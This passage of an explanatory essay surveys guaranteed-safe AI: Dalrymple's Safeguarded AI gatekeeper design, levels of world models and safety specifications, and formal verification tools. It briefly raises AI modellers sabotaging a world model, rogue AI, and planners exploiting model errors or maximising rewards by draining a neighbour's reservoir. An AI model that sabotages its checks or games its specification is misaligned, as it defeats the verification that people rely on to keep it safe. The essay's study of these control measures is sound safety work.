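In reply, davidad accepted the second possibility. The planning step would contain the general intelligence, which formal specifications and verification would direct at the right objective. Drexler likewise allows an arbitrarily capable model to fill any role in an open agency. Davidad also agreed that the plan avoids the central problem of alignment, if that problem is to build a system that humanity could happily defer to forever.

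Another commenter thought this set the bar too high. The commenter saw the central problem as building a system that gains new understanding and uses it for an impressive task without killing anyone, and guessed that the danger would arise in the modelling step. Davidad answered that modelling would mostly consolidate existing science, and that the new ideas would come from engineering, which is part of the planning step, where the verifier checks the result.

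Davidad's answer moves the difficulty from the planner to the world model and specification, which is an improvement if these are easier for people to check. Dalrymple and colleagues give some reason to think they are, pointing out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. But in Kolly and Segerie's account, the AI modellers are close to human-level general intelligence. Human reviewers would have to catch their mistakes, and any deliberate sabotage, in a model that covers a large part of human science.

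Soares also expected undivided AI systems to become dangerous before a divided one could help. Kolly and Segerie were similarly concerned that the major AI companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year while the plan was carried out.

### The gatekeeper workflow

In February 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency published the first version of Dalrymple's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. A month later Dalrymple added a note to the original post saying that the thesis had made it largely outdated. Dalrymple stopped using "Open Agency Architecture" as a name but still regarded Safeguarded AI as an open agency architecture in the general sense.

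The new design centred on a gatekeeper, which lets an AI system act only within a verified specification. Developers would build it by adapting the most capable existing AI models for three jobs. One set of models would help experts write the world model and the specification. Another set would search for proofs that bound the probability of harm and would provide certificates for a formally verified checker. Developers would then train a further copy of one of these models to be a controller that is easy to verify. Whenever the verifier found a situation in which the controller broke the specification, they could add that situation to the training data and try again.

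The workflow still separated modelling, planning and acting, but applied this separation to one task at a time. The 2022 design had a single top-level policy that might build infrastructure on a planetary scale. The thesis instead aimed for a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Engineers already understand such systems fairly well, so modelling one is a much smaller project than modelling everything relevant to human survival.

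Dalrymple still hoped that AI with safety guarantees would eventually defend humanity against rogue AI, and the commercial demonstrations were meant to make AI developers willing to wait for it. In a simplified game-theoretic model, Dalrymple assumed that people currently expected the safe route to take 30 years and to yield 3% of the profits of unconstrained AI in the meantime. At those values, no developer would want to cooperate. A successful programme might change these expectations to 13 years and 6%, and each developer would then do best to follow the safe route as long as the others did.

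## Building the world model

A verifier's bound holds in the world model, so its value in the real world depends on how people built the model and how well others can check it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model from W0 to W5, by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

| Level | Example | What an auditor could inspect | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
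| W0: no world model | A chatbot trained on text and human ratings | Training data and test results | Any assumption about the world, since nobody wrote them down |
| W1: a trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts a robot's next camera images | How well its predictions match recorded data | Predictions about anything outside the data |
| W2: a learned generator of causal models | A network that proposes explanations of an epidemic | Whether it gives enough credence to epidemiologists' own models | Bad explanations that it also finds credible |
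| W3: causal models that experts have audited in full | A grid model with a failure rate for every power station | Every variable, cause and probability | An omission or a wrong number that all the experts accepted |
| W4: a model with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical law | A proposed chip that erases its secret keys if anyone opens it | The proof and the physics it starts from | Facts that physics does not settle, such as how the factory built the chip |
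| W5: no world model, because the property holds in every possible world | The rule that a tank's pump is off at readings of 80 litres or more | The controller's code and the proof | Whether the property is enough for safety |

Neither W0 nor W5 has a world model. At W0 the developers rely on unstated assumptions about the world, whereas at W5 they need no such assumptions because they prove that the policy has the required property in every possible world. The pump rule qualifies for W5 because it concerns only the controller's input and output. "The tank never overflows" does not qualify, because in some possible world rain pours in through the roof. Even "the pump is off" fails in a world where the wiring is faulty, so the W5 property is only about the command. W5 therefore offers the greatest certainty, but about very few of the things that matter for physical safety.

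W1 covers most of what AI researchers now call world models. *Towards Safe World Models*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, describes flaws in these models that an auditor could miss. A network that compresses its observations may discard information about a hazard, and one that generates realistic video may still get the physics wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive accuracy alone cannot show that a model is safe to use.

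One system can mix levels. Dalrymple and colleagues expect engineers to have stronger models of sensors, for example, than of the people around them.

### Models written by engineers

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and scientists do the same for epidemics and particle physics. The people who write a model know its assumptions and where it applies. Dalrymple and colleagues place this method at W4 or W5, which is hard to reconcile with their own definitions. Most of these models contain measured values and approximations, and nobody has derived them from physical law by formal proof, so W3 seems a better fit.

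Some handwritten models have a bound on their error. Engineers can replace a slow simulation of air flowing over a wing with a much smaller set of equations, called a reduced-order model. For linear systems, classical theory gives a bound on each prediction's error in advance. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) notes that no accepted method provides a comparable bound for a neural network's predictions.

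Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may be unable to write accurate models of human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. In her 2026 revision of Dalrymple's programme thesis, Nora Ammann lists climate, epidemics and macroeconomics among the subjects she hopes to see modelled formally, but suggests that verification in these areas may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model can still be wrong, so this would be a much weaker basis for a safety guarantee.

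### Programs written by language models

Language models could write much of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having them write probabilistic programs, which make random choices as they run and so describe a distribution over outcomes. Experts could then read the programs. The world model would reach level W2, W3 or possibly W4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it.

Most recent experiments use ordinary code, without the probabilities. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs from the rules of three small simulated worlds, including a queue of hospital patients. The programs matched the true rules exactly in all 24 test runs of 20 steps. A language model that predicted each next state directly made at least one mistake in every run. Errors accumulate over a run, so even a 1%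 chance of error per step would leave only 82% of 20-step runs fully correct.

Schwoebel and colleagues call their programs "verified", but they mean only that a program runs, respects some declared constraints and passes tests. When they used a weaker language model, all its programs passed these checks, but none got every branch of the rules right.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how much a small omission from a world model can matter. In one board game, a tiebreak rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of those between competent players. A model without the rule correctly predicted every move in the test sample and at least 98% of the positions that a planner visited. Yet a player that planned with this model scored 40.4% against an opponent with the full rules, compared with 49.5% for a player that also had the full rules.

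If a rule matters in a fraction r of random games, the chance that N sampled games all miss it is (1 − r)ᴺ. When r is 2.5%, a sample of 40 games misses the rule 36% of the time, and it takes about 120 games to bring this below 5%. When r is 1 in 10,000, getting below 5% takes about 30,000 games. This is the rule of three again, applied to tests of the world model.

In Aguilar Martín's experiments, the language models encoded the rules they were given but never inferred the missing one, even when given more examples, including ones chosen to show it. Language models can infer rules in other settings. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an AI agent that played 25 puzzle games without instructions, wrote a Python model of each and revised it whenever an observation contradicted it. The agent fully solved 15 of the games. An agent that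 explores can look for evidence about a rule, which may explain some of the difference.

It also helps to test the model where the policy will use it. Aguilar Martín built a second game in which a faulty model passed a test of 2,000 random games and then lost every match. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault. For guaranteed-safe AI, engineers should therefore test a world model on the situations that the proposed policy would create, and retest it when the policy changes. However, Aguilar Martín could compare the models with the true rules, which nobody can do for a power grid.

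Code at least makes some errors visible. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) used language models to write physics programs from recorded data, and raised the score on a block-pushing task from 12.8% to 92.3%. One program for that task treated the block as a circle and rotated it about the wrong point. A reader can find such a mistake in the code, whereas in a neural network it would be spread over many weights.

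### Learning a distribution over theories

When nobody can write down the rules, a learning system has to infer them from data. Many machine-learning methods produce a single model, which can be confidently wrong in new situations. Bayesian learning keeps a set of theories and assigns each theory T a probability P(T | D) given the data D.

Suppose two theories explain a year of pump records equally well, but the temperature never fell below −10°C that year. For a day at −15°C, one theory gives a 0.1% chance that the pump jams and the other gives 20%. If the theories were equally probable before the records were considered, they still are, so averaging their forecasts gives about 10%. A method that kept only the first theory would forecast 0.1%. The theories can also be causal models, which describe what happens when somebody intervenes. An AI system that will act on the world needs causal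 models because a correlation in past data may disappear once the system starts to act.

Exact Bayesian learning usually takes too much computation. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two approximations. A generative flow network is a neural network that learns to sample theories in proportion to their probability. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a population of candidate theories and reweights them as data arrive. Both should approach the right distribution as computation increases, but an auditor cannot tell from this how close they are today. Neither can recover a theory missing from the original set. Yoshua Bengio's agenda uses this kind of learning to bound the probability of harm.

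### Sound abstractions of physical law

The most ambitious method starts from physics. Engineers would write a simple model and prove that it is a sound abstraction of the detailed physical system, so that a safety proof in the simple model also holds for the real system.

The formal condition is f ; a ⪯ a ; g. Here f is the detailed system's dynamics, g is the simple model's dynamics, and a is a relation that translates detailed states into simple ones. The semicolon means "then", and ⪯ means "allows no more than". Any result we can get by running the detailed system for one step and then translating must also be one we can get by translating first and then running the simple model for one step.

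For the water tank, the detailed state is the exact level. The simple model has three states: Low (below 80 litres), High (80 to 100) and Over (above 100). The earlier proof showed that Low and High can lead only to Low or High. If the simple model allows exactly these moves, it is sound. It never reaches Over from Low or High, so the real tank cannot overflow. If the pump could add 25 litres a minute, a tank at 79 litres could reach 104, which is a move from Low to Over that the simple model leaves out. The model would then be unsound, and its proof would not show that the real tank is safe.

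A sound model may also allow things that cannot happen. In this model, an empty tank can go from Low to High in one minute, although filling it to 80 litres takes at least 16 minutes. The engineers therefore could not use the model to prove that an empty tank takes at least ten minutes to reach 80 litres. They would need more states, which would make verification slower. Researchers already build finite abstractions of continuous systems and express uncertainty in them with ranges of probabilities, as *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes.

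Modeling the world at the level of fundamental physics would take an immense amount of computation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a chain of abstractions, like the one that connects fluids to molecules, atoms and elementary particles. They think current physics is completely accurate in some domains, since effects such as quantum gravity seem irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification would then have to forbid the AI from moving the system outside those domains.

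Physics alone would still not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on how human cells happen to be built, which scientists have to learn by observation. A W4 model of a drug factory would therefore include biological facts that are less well supported than its physics.

### Leaving people's behaviour open

A world model often has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues would use what they call nondeterminism, leaving human behaviour open as a set of possibilities, as with the household's use of water. One reason is that a highly accurate model of a person would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

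The drawback is a looser bound. Suppose a warehouse robot's brakes fail on at most one in 10,000 passes by a doorway, and the robot hits a worker only if the brakes fail just as the worker steps out. The engineers could model the worker in three ways.

| Assumption about the worker | Bound on a collision per pass |
|---|---|
| Steps out on one pass in 1,000, independently of the brakes | 1 in 10 million |
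| Steps out on at most one pass in 50, whether or not the brakes work | 1 in 500,000 |
| May step out on any pass | 1 in 10,000 |

With a limit of one in a million, the robot passes only under the first model. Under the other two, the engineers would have to slow it down or add a second brake. But the first bound fails if workers get used to the robot and become careless, while the third holds whatever they do.

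Allowing for any human behaviour works well when a machine can protect people without knowing what they will do, but badly when the outcome depends mostly on their choices. If an AI system gives advice and its users might respond in any way, almost every answer has some possible response that is harmful, so the verifier will reject nearly everything. The engineers then have to exclude some behaviours, and each exclusion is an assumption that someone has to defend.

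### Whether a learned model's accuracy survives planning

Suppose a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a policy proved safe in the model for n steps should then be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, this gives 97.6% for 24 steps. But the bound ε has to hold for the policy the planner chooses, and developers usually measure it on data from other policies.

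*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured the difference in simulation, using published neural world models that predict features of future camera images. In one task, an agent had to go through a door between two rooms. The planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the best predicted results, sampled again around those, and repeated this for 30 rounds. After each round, the researchers ran the current plan in the simulator.

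Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the model predicted ever better results. A longer search finds more plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them. The effect varied widely across 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

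The model's predicted cost separated failed plans from successful ones about as well as guessing. Tian and colleagues found a partial remedy, in which a second network infers the actions from the predicted states and the planner avoids plans whose actions differ from the inferred ones. This raised success in the two-room task from 39% to 76%. Some of the original failures came from incorrect position labels in the training data, and a model retrained on corrected labels reached 82%, but neither remedy provides a bound.

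Other researchers have proved bounds for learned models, but under restrictive conditions. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) bounds how much worse a plan made with the model can be than the best plan. The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps and depends on the model's error for the action it predicts worst. The training data would therefore have to cover actions that a sensible operator never takes.

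Another approach keeps the new policy close to the one that collected the data. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, bound the gap between a policy's average reward in the model and in the real environment. Their theorem requires that no action become more than 1/γ times as likely as before, where the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. At a common value of 0.99, an action can become only about 1% more likely per update. Their practical algorithm discourages larger changes but does not forbid them. Across 57 Atari games, it scored higher than two standard methods, but a variant that trained its policy entirely inside the learned model scored lower than both.

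*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the model's errors and leaves a safety margin around each plan. It divides the permitted probability of failure equally among the steps, then uses recorded transitions that the model did not train on to find an error size that the model rarely exceeds. With a 5% limit over 20 steps, each step gets 0.25%, and the method needs at least 399 such transitions. Limiting the chance of a blackout to one in 100,000 over 24 hourly steps would require about 2.4 million transitions, or some 270 years of hourly records.

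Their guarantee also assumes that errors during planning are statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones, an assumption that failed in the two-room task. Nath and colleagues address this by recording varied, randomised runs and keeping the planner in regions that the data cover. They report better safety than earlier methods in simulation and on real robots, but the guarantee still depends on this assumption.

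In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) says that current estimates of such errors are too conservative and often tied to fixed data. For example, a delivery robot finds a shortcut that it has rarely used. The robot has never encountered the forklifts there, so its model predicts that the route is safe. Delgrange proposes that the verifier treat such routes as uncertified until the robot has collected more data, and that it update its error estimates as the robot learns. This proposal is a research agenda, not yet a working system.

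### Is the model simpler than the policy?

One alternative to building a world model is to turn a neural network's policy into something people can read, and to prove safety from that. Dalrymple and colleagues think building a world model may be easier, as in their example of chess, but acknowledge that this may vary by domain.

Evidence from board games suggests that language models can write usable world models. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, a language model wrote the rules of Connect Four as code, and an ordinary search program used that code to choose moves. The search program beat the same language model playing directly by 29 games to 1. The code was short enough to read, and the program's skill came from the search.

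But people invented the rules of chess and Connect Four, and the rules do not predict what the opponent will do. In physical tasks, the policy can be much simpler than the world model. A fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, without modelling spin, wind or air resistance. In medicine, "never give penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy" is one line, while Dalrymple and colleagues' own sketch of a diagnostic system requires a model of the human body. Verification can also be hard when the model is simple. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can check a strong player's policy against every possible sequence of replies.

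Even a readable policy can't be called safe without some world model. The tank controller's rule is clear, but it prevents an overflow only because the pump adds at most 5 litres a minute. How much the model has to contain depends on the specification. To prove that a fielding robot never hits the fence, engineers need its top speed and stopping distance, but they need no assumptions about the ball's flight.

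## Formal languages for models and specifications

The water tank from the earlier proof combines four kinds of behaviour. Its water level changes continuously, its pump is in one of two discrete states (working or jammed), jams occur at random, and the household's water use is unspecified. Engineers have good notations for each kind separately, but a verifier needs one model in which all four interact.

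In an April 2024 call for research proposals, Dalrymple wrote that a language for such models should be able to describe differential equations, random processes, games between several players and probabilistic programs. Engineers should be able to switch a model between modes, run several models side by side, feed the output of one into another, and prove that one is a sound abstraction of another. The language should be able to represent a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box, since the controller may be such a network. A change to one component should require only a correspondingly small change to the proof.

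Dalrymple also wants the language to suit the people who audit the world model, as well as the proof software.

### A framework for many languages

Dalrymple rejects basing such a language on what computer scientists call an ontology, a fixed list of the kinds of thing in the world and their possible relations. Dalrymple quotes the AI researcher Rich Sutton's argument that the world's complexity is endless and that designers should build in only general methods for capturing it. For example, a list made for power grids would have no entry for infections, but a modeller may need to represent both because a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity.

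The programme therefore seeks a "meta-ontology", a framework in which people can define new kinds of thing as they need them. Differential equations are one example. They require a model to consist of quantities and their rates of change, but the quantities can be litres of water or numbers of infected people. Ammann's 2026 revision of Dalrymple's thesis keeps this aim and compares the hoped-for result to the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which became the basis of SQL databases.

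A more general language can be harder to audit, because it rejects fewer mistakes. Ink & Switch's *Changing the frame*, an essay from a project in the programme, gives the example of spreadsheets, which accept almost anything and so leave the designer's assumptions unstated. The essay recommends narrow languages, with tools for changing them when they prove too narrow.

Its main example uses American flight records, in which each flight belongs to one direction of a trip and each direction belongs to a ticket. The modeller adds a rule that a flight's ticket must match its direction's ticket. A type checker, a program that tests whether data fit the declared rules, then rejects any record that breaks the modeller's rule, even if a language model wrote the record. This approach is compatible with a meta-ontology, since a general framework can contain many narrow languages.

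### Four notations for one tank

A probabilistic program describes a system as a procedure. The version below also includes open choices, marked "any".

```
every minute:
    draw   = any amount from 0 to level
    inflow = any amount from 0 to 5 if pump is jammed or level < 80, otherwise 0
    level  = level − draw + inflow
every day, if pump is working:
    pump becomes jammed with probability q,
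    where q is any value from 0.00001 to 0.0001
```

An auditor can dispute each line of the program. For example, a broken pump stays broken in the program, which is wrong if the building has a technician.

The power grid model was a Markov decision process with intervals, which engineers can write as a table. The table below describes the tank's pump. It omits the water level and adds some invented maintenance figures.

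| State today | Action | Chance that the state changes by tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Leave it alone | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |
| Working | Service it | 0.000005 to 0.00002 |
| Jammed | Leave it alone | 0 |
| Jammed | Call the technician | 0.9 to 1 |

The backward calculation works directly on such a table, but the table grows quickly. If one technician looks after 20 pumps and can repair one at a time, a table that tracks every pump needs about 11.5 million states.

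A Petri net describes the same 20 pumps much more briefly. It has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. As Ink & Switch explains, a transition can fire only when its input places contain tokens. It then consumes those tokens and produces new ones in its output places.

| Transition | Takes one token from | Puts one token in |
|---|---|---|
| Jam | Working | Jammed |
| Start repair | Jammed and Technician free | Under repair |
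| Finish repair | Under repair | Working and Technician free |

The net starts with 20 tokens in Working and one in Technician free. No transition changes the total number of tokens in Technician free and Under repair, which is always one, so two pumps can never be under repair at once, whatever the order of events. If the pumps are interchangeable, a verifier only has to count the tokens in each place, and there are 41 possible combinations. A basic Petri net has no probabilities or water levels, but Dalrymple's list of research questions includes an extended kind whose tokens carry quantities that change partly at random.

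Specifications can be written in probabilistic computation tree logic, a standard notation for requirements about probability and time. For example, if one step is a day, P≤0.003 [ ¬alarm U≤30 overflow ] means that the probability of an overflow within 30 days with no earlier alarm must be at most 0.003.

| Symbol | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| P≤0.003 | "The probability is at most 0.3% that |
| ¬alarm | the alarm stays silent |
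| U≤30 | until, within 30 days, |
| overflow | the tank overflows." |

As before, the requirement must hold for every value and choice that the model allows.

### What rewards cannot express

In reinforcement learning, developers usually state a task as a reward, which is a number for each action in each state. The controller learns to maximise the total reward. Rewards of this kind cannot express some simple requirements.

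Suppose a controller fills the tank every morning and every evening, from either the mains or a well. Either source is fine, but mixing them makes the water cloudy, so the owner wants the same source at both times. The evening reward must therefore be higher for whichever source the controller used that morning. But if the state records only the time of day, the evening rewards are the same whichever source was used, so no reward can meet this condition in both cases. In temporal logic, the requirement is G mains ∨ G well, which means "always the mains, or always the well".

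The owner can repair the reward by adding the morning's source to the state, but extra memory does not help when a requirement concerns what could happen but doesn't. Suppose a manual shut-off valve must be usable at every moment. If nobody touches the valve for a month, the month's events are the same whether or not it works, and so is a reward calculated from them. Computation tree logic, which has no probabilities, can express the requirement as AG EX off, meaning that at every moment on every path, some possible next step turns the water off.

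Unlike a formula, which is either true or false of a plan, a reward can rank two safe plans by how much water they deliver. Engineers can use a formula to set the safety limit and a reward to choose among the plans that meet it.

### Combining chance with open choice

Dalrymple objects to replacing every open choice with a probability distribution that treats all the possibilities alike, because many sets of possibilities have no natural distribution. Suppose a pipe has a round hole with a radius of up to 2 millimetres. The chance that the radius is below 1 millimetre is 50% if every radius is equally likely, but 25% if every area is equally likely. Not knowing the size of the hole gives no reason to prefer either figure.

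Credal sets avoid this choice, and Dalrymple suggests convex ones as a baseline for combining the two kinds of uncertainty. A set of distributions is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. Including mixtures is reasonable because a household that could behave in two ways could also toss a coin to decide between them. It does not loosen a bound on harm, since the probability of harm under a mixture lies between the probabilities under the distributions being mixed. If the set has finitely many corners, a verifier can find the worst case for a single step by checking only those.

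But the order of events then matters. Suppose a device randomly chooses one of two pipes to inspect, and a vandal chooses one to damage. If the vandal chooses first, the inspection has exactly a 50% chance of finding the damage. If the device chooses first and the vandal can see the result, the chance can be anything from 0 to 100%. Swapping two lines of a program can therefore change its meaning, even when neither line refers to the other. Dalrymple calls this "very inconvenient for probabilistic programming" and lists a possible remedy, based on naming the variables, as an open question.

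### From the parts to the whole

Much of the programme's theory uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things combine. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) separates a system from its interface, which is everything other systems can send to it or observe about it. A composition pattern specifies how the interfaces connect, often as a diagram of boxes and wires. Putting systems into the boxes produces a larger system.

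A compositionality theorem derives a fact about a system from facts about its parts and how they are connected. Such theorems need conditions, because a system can lack a property that all its parts have. A microphone and a loudspeaker are each stable, but they howl if the loudspeaker feeds back into the microphone. Libkind and Myers accept that the parts may determine only some of the behaviour of the whole. The abstract approach lets mathematicians prove a rule once and apply it to many kinds of system.

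*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) develops such rules. Each part comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Suppose one engineer proves that an upper tank never overflows and never releases more than 5 litres a minute if the mains supply at most 4. Another proves that a lower tank never overflows if it receives at most 5 litres a minute. If the upper tank drains into the lower one, the first guarantee satisfies the second assumption. Neither tank overflows as long as the mains supply at most 4 litres a minute, and neither engineer needs the other's model to show this.

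### Composing Lyapunov functions

Capucci and Myers apply the same idea to stability. *Dynamical Systems as Functorial Realisations of Abstract Evolution Shapes* (2026) describes a Lyapunov function as an energy-like quantity that measures how far a system is from its desired state. If the quantity never increases, the system never gets farther from that state, by this measure, than it was at the start. Engineers can check this without solving the equations of motion.

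For example, suppose a boiler room differs from its target temperature by x degrees, and a is a disturbance from the weather. Then x changes at the rate x′ = −x + a, where the −x term pulls the room back toward its target. A neighbouring room differs from its target by y degrees, and half of the boiler room's error is added to its rate of change, so y′ = −y + x/2.

Take x² and y² as the Lyapunov functions of the two rooms. Calculus gives (x²)′ = −2x² + 2ax. Since 2ax is never more than x² + a², it follows that

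(x²)′ ≤ −x² + a².

The same argument for the second room gives

(y²)′ ≤ −y² + x²/4.

The term x²/4 is the most that the boiler room can contribute to the second room's error. It is at most a quarter of x² + y², so adding the two lines gives

(x² + y²)′ ≤ a² − ¾(x² + y²).

If the weather never contributes more than 3 degrees, a² is at most 9, and x² + y² falls whenever it is above 12. In the long run, neither room can be more than about 3.5 degrees from its target.

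Capucci and Myers call the fraction of one quarter the slack. In this example the combined function is a valid certificate because the slack is below 1. In general, the slack must be large enough for the first system's guarantee to cover the second system's assumption. (Their worked example prints this condition with the wrong index, but their general rule gives the version used here.)

A slack above 1 does not prove that the system is unstable. If the second room received twice the boiler room's error, the slack would be 4 and x² + y² would fail as a certificate, although the rooms would still be stable. Using 8x² + y² instead reduces the slack to one half. But if each room received twice the other's error, no choice of weights would work, and the temperature errors would grow without limit.

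Slacks also add up when engineers connect systems one at a time. In a chain of five rooms like the original two, the four connections would use a total slack of 1, and the certificate would fail. Connecting all five rooms in one step needs a slack of only one quarter.

This rule still requires someone to find a suitable function for each part. It also covers only differential equations without random events, so it gives no bound on the probability of harm. Capucci and Myers leave practical software to future work, along with an extension to the certificates researchers use for random systems.

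### What the theory teams have produced

Under the 2024 call, one lead author was to deliver a single, dissertation-length definition of the programme's languages in a phase ending in September 2026. Ammann's May 2026 revision of Dalrymple's thesis still described this definition as an aim, and ARIA's *Funded projects* page calls it an "intended output". David Jaz Myers was meant to integrate the formalisms of many separate teams, which Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) describes as "a huge job", but Dalrymple had already changed the plan by the time that post was published.

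The teams have produced theorems, such as those of Capucci and Myers, and a working modelling tool called CatColab. The Topos Institute, a research organisation that specialises in applied category theory, announced the first version in *Introducing CatColab* (2024). Users choose a formal language, build a model in it and share the model with others. The institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026) added the ability to join Petri nets.

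Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) describes a release that lets users join models in any of the tool's languages by sharing variables. In one example, they build a food chain by joining two copies of a predator-and-prey model at the rabbits, which are the predators in one copy and the prey in the other. Users can also write, combine and simulate differential equations with polynomial terms. A connection to more advanced simulation software was only a proof of concept, and none of the new features proves a bound on a probability. Version 0.6, from June, was still the latest release on Topos Institute's blog at the end of November 2026.

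The tool may help auditors even without proofs. In *Extending mass-action semantics, Part 1*, Hosgood (2026) turns a system of differential equations into a diagram and reports that doing so can expose implicit assumptions.

### Is the language too general to compute with?

The 2024 call prioritized short descriptions over low computing requirements, but a model with a short description can take a great deal of computation to analyze. With 300 pumps that each behave differently, the three-line Petri net would have more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. No algorithm can determine, for every unrestricted program, whether it will ever reach a bad state.

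Dalrymple concedes that exact reasoning may be intractable. Neural networks could approximate it, or guide search algorithms that would otherwise take too long. An approximation may not give a sound bound, but a guided search can still produce a certificate. If the search fails, engineers need a simpler controller or a coarser model.

Another answer is to write each component in a narrow language that has efficient algorithms, and to use the general framework only to connect the components. Composition then limits the work, because the five rooms need five small checks and one check of the connections. For a system that combines random failures with open choices, this saving depends on having similar composition rules for probabilistic certificates.

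## Writing the safety specification

A proof shows only that a policy meets the specification as written, so people can still come to harm if the specification leaves something out. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of writing specifications from S0 to S7, again by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

| Level | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| S0: no specification | A language model that only learns to predict text | Anything, since nobody has stated what counts as unsafe |
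| S1: human judges rely on their intuitions | A chatbot trained on people's ratings of its answers | Harms that a judge cannot see in the answer |
| S2: rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A chatbot trained by a second model that applies a list of written principles | The second model may misread the principles |
| S3: handwritten formal rules for limited properties | "The tank never overflows" | Harms outside the rules |
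| S4: formal rules with neural networks for some of the concepts | "The car stays a metre away from anything this network classifies as a person" | People whom the network fails to recognise |
| S5: formal rules that AI writes in parts and people audit in full | Several hundred clauses about voltages, repairs and hospitals on a power grid | A mistake that the auditors overlook |
| S6: handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | A definition of harm that covers everyone an assistant's advice might affect | Cases that the definition gets wrong |
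| S7: everything people might want, in every context | A complete formal account of human values | Nobody knows how to write one |

Engineers routinely write S3 specifications for robots, drones and medical devices. This is much harder when a system has no fixed task. Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice requires a detailed world model, because the harm depends on facts about the user's life. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then someone has to find out what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that an AI system's behaviour puts bounds on how much harm it expects from a decision, but doesn't determine the exact amount.

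### Specifications that a policy can fully satisfy

Guaranteed-safe AI does not need S7, because a specification only has to exclude unacceptable outcomes. A drug-design system needs a limit on the toxicity of its molecules, but it doesn't need a theory of which diseases matter most. Even for preventing a global catastrophe, davidad looked for a much weaker property, Q. Everything that people would endorse on reflection should imply Q, and Q should imply that the AI does not kill everyone. Many properties might meet both conditions, and any of them would be sufficient.

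Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a policy can satisfy the specification completely, so that the planner gains nothing by doing more. Suppose a town needs a million litres of water a day. If a planner scores a point for every litre, it can always score higher by delivering more. A plan that drains a neighbouring town's reservoir to deliver two million litres scores twice as much as one that delivers only what the town needs. If the specification instead requires at least a million litres a day, both plans satisfy it and the second million litres add nothing to the score.

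The specification needs a threshold within reach, such as a 99.9% probability of delivering a million litres. An upper limit on the score is not enough, because a planner that maximises this probability can never score above 1 but can keep raising it from 99.9% to 99.99% and beyond with more pumps, reserves and guards. The threshold only removes the reason to drain the neighbour's reservoir, so the specification needs another clause to forbid draining it.

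### Limits on bad outcomes

The simplest safety property requires a system to stay out of a set of bad states, B, which means the state sₜ must lie outside B at every time t up to the horizon. The water tank met such a specification, but in most real systems every policy has some chance of reaching a bad state, so no policy would satisfy it.

Engineers can instead limit the probability of entering B before the horizon, as in the grid example. A single limit treats all the states in B alike, so a five-minute blackout counts as much as a five-day one. A specification can give them different weights:

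P(short blackout) + 1,000 × P(long blackout) ≤ 1%.

A controller with a 0.5% risk of a short blackout could then have at most a 0.0005% risk of a long one. The factor of 1,000 is a value judgement, and people will disagree about it.

Properties of this kind can also apply to a whole system when nobody can specify its parts. For self-driving cars, Seshia et al. suggest a minimum distance from obstacles. Suppose a car must stop at least 2 metres from any obstacle, travels at 15 metres per second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. If its camera can see 40 metres ahead, the car has 19.25 metres to spare, which it covers in about 1.3 seconds. The vision system can therefore miss a stationary obstacle in some images, as long as it does not miss it for 1.3 seconds in a row. This requirement is easier to meet than recognising every pedestrian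 in every image, but the proof still depends on evidence that the vision system meets it.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

An absolute limit can be too strict when the danger exists anyway. If 5% of patients with some disease die whatever doctors do, a 1% limit on deaths would rule out every treatment. Ammann's 2026 revision of Dalrymple's thesis suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. In its simplest form, the requirement is

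P(harm under the policy) − P(harm if the AI does nothing) ≤ ε,

where ε is the extra risk that people accept. Davidad's 2022 architecture included a similar idea. While the AI was building its first planetary infrastructure, the specification would score only the difference that its own actions made.

How safe a policy looks depends heavily on the baseline. If a controller already runs the grid, doing nothing causes a blackout, so almost any policy looks safe compared with doing nothing. The performance of human operators would be a more demanding baseline.

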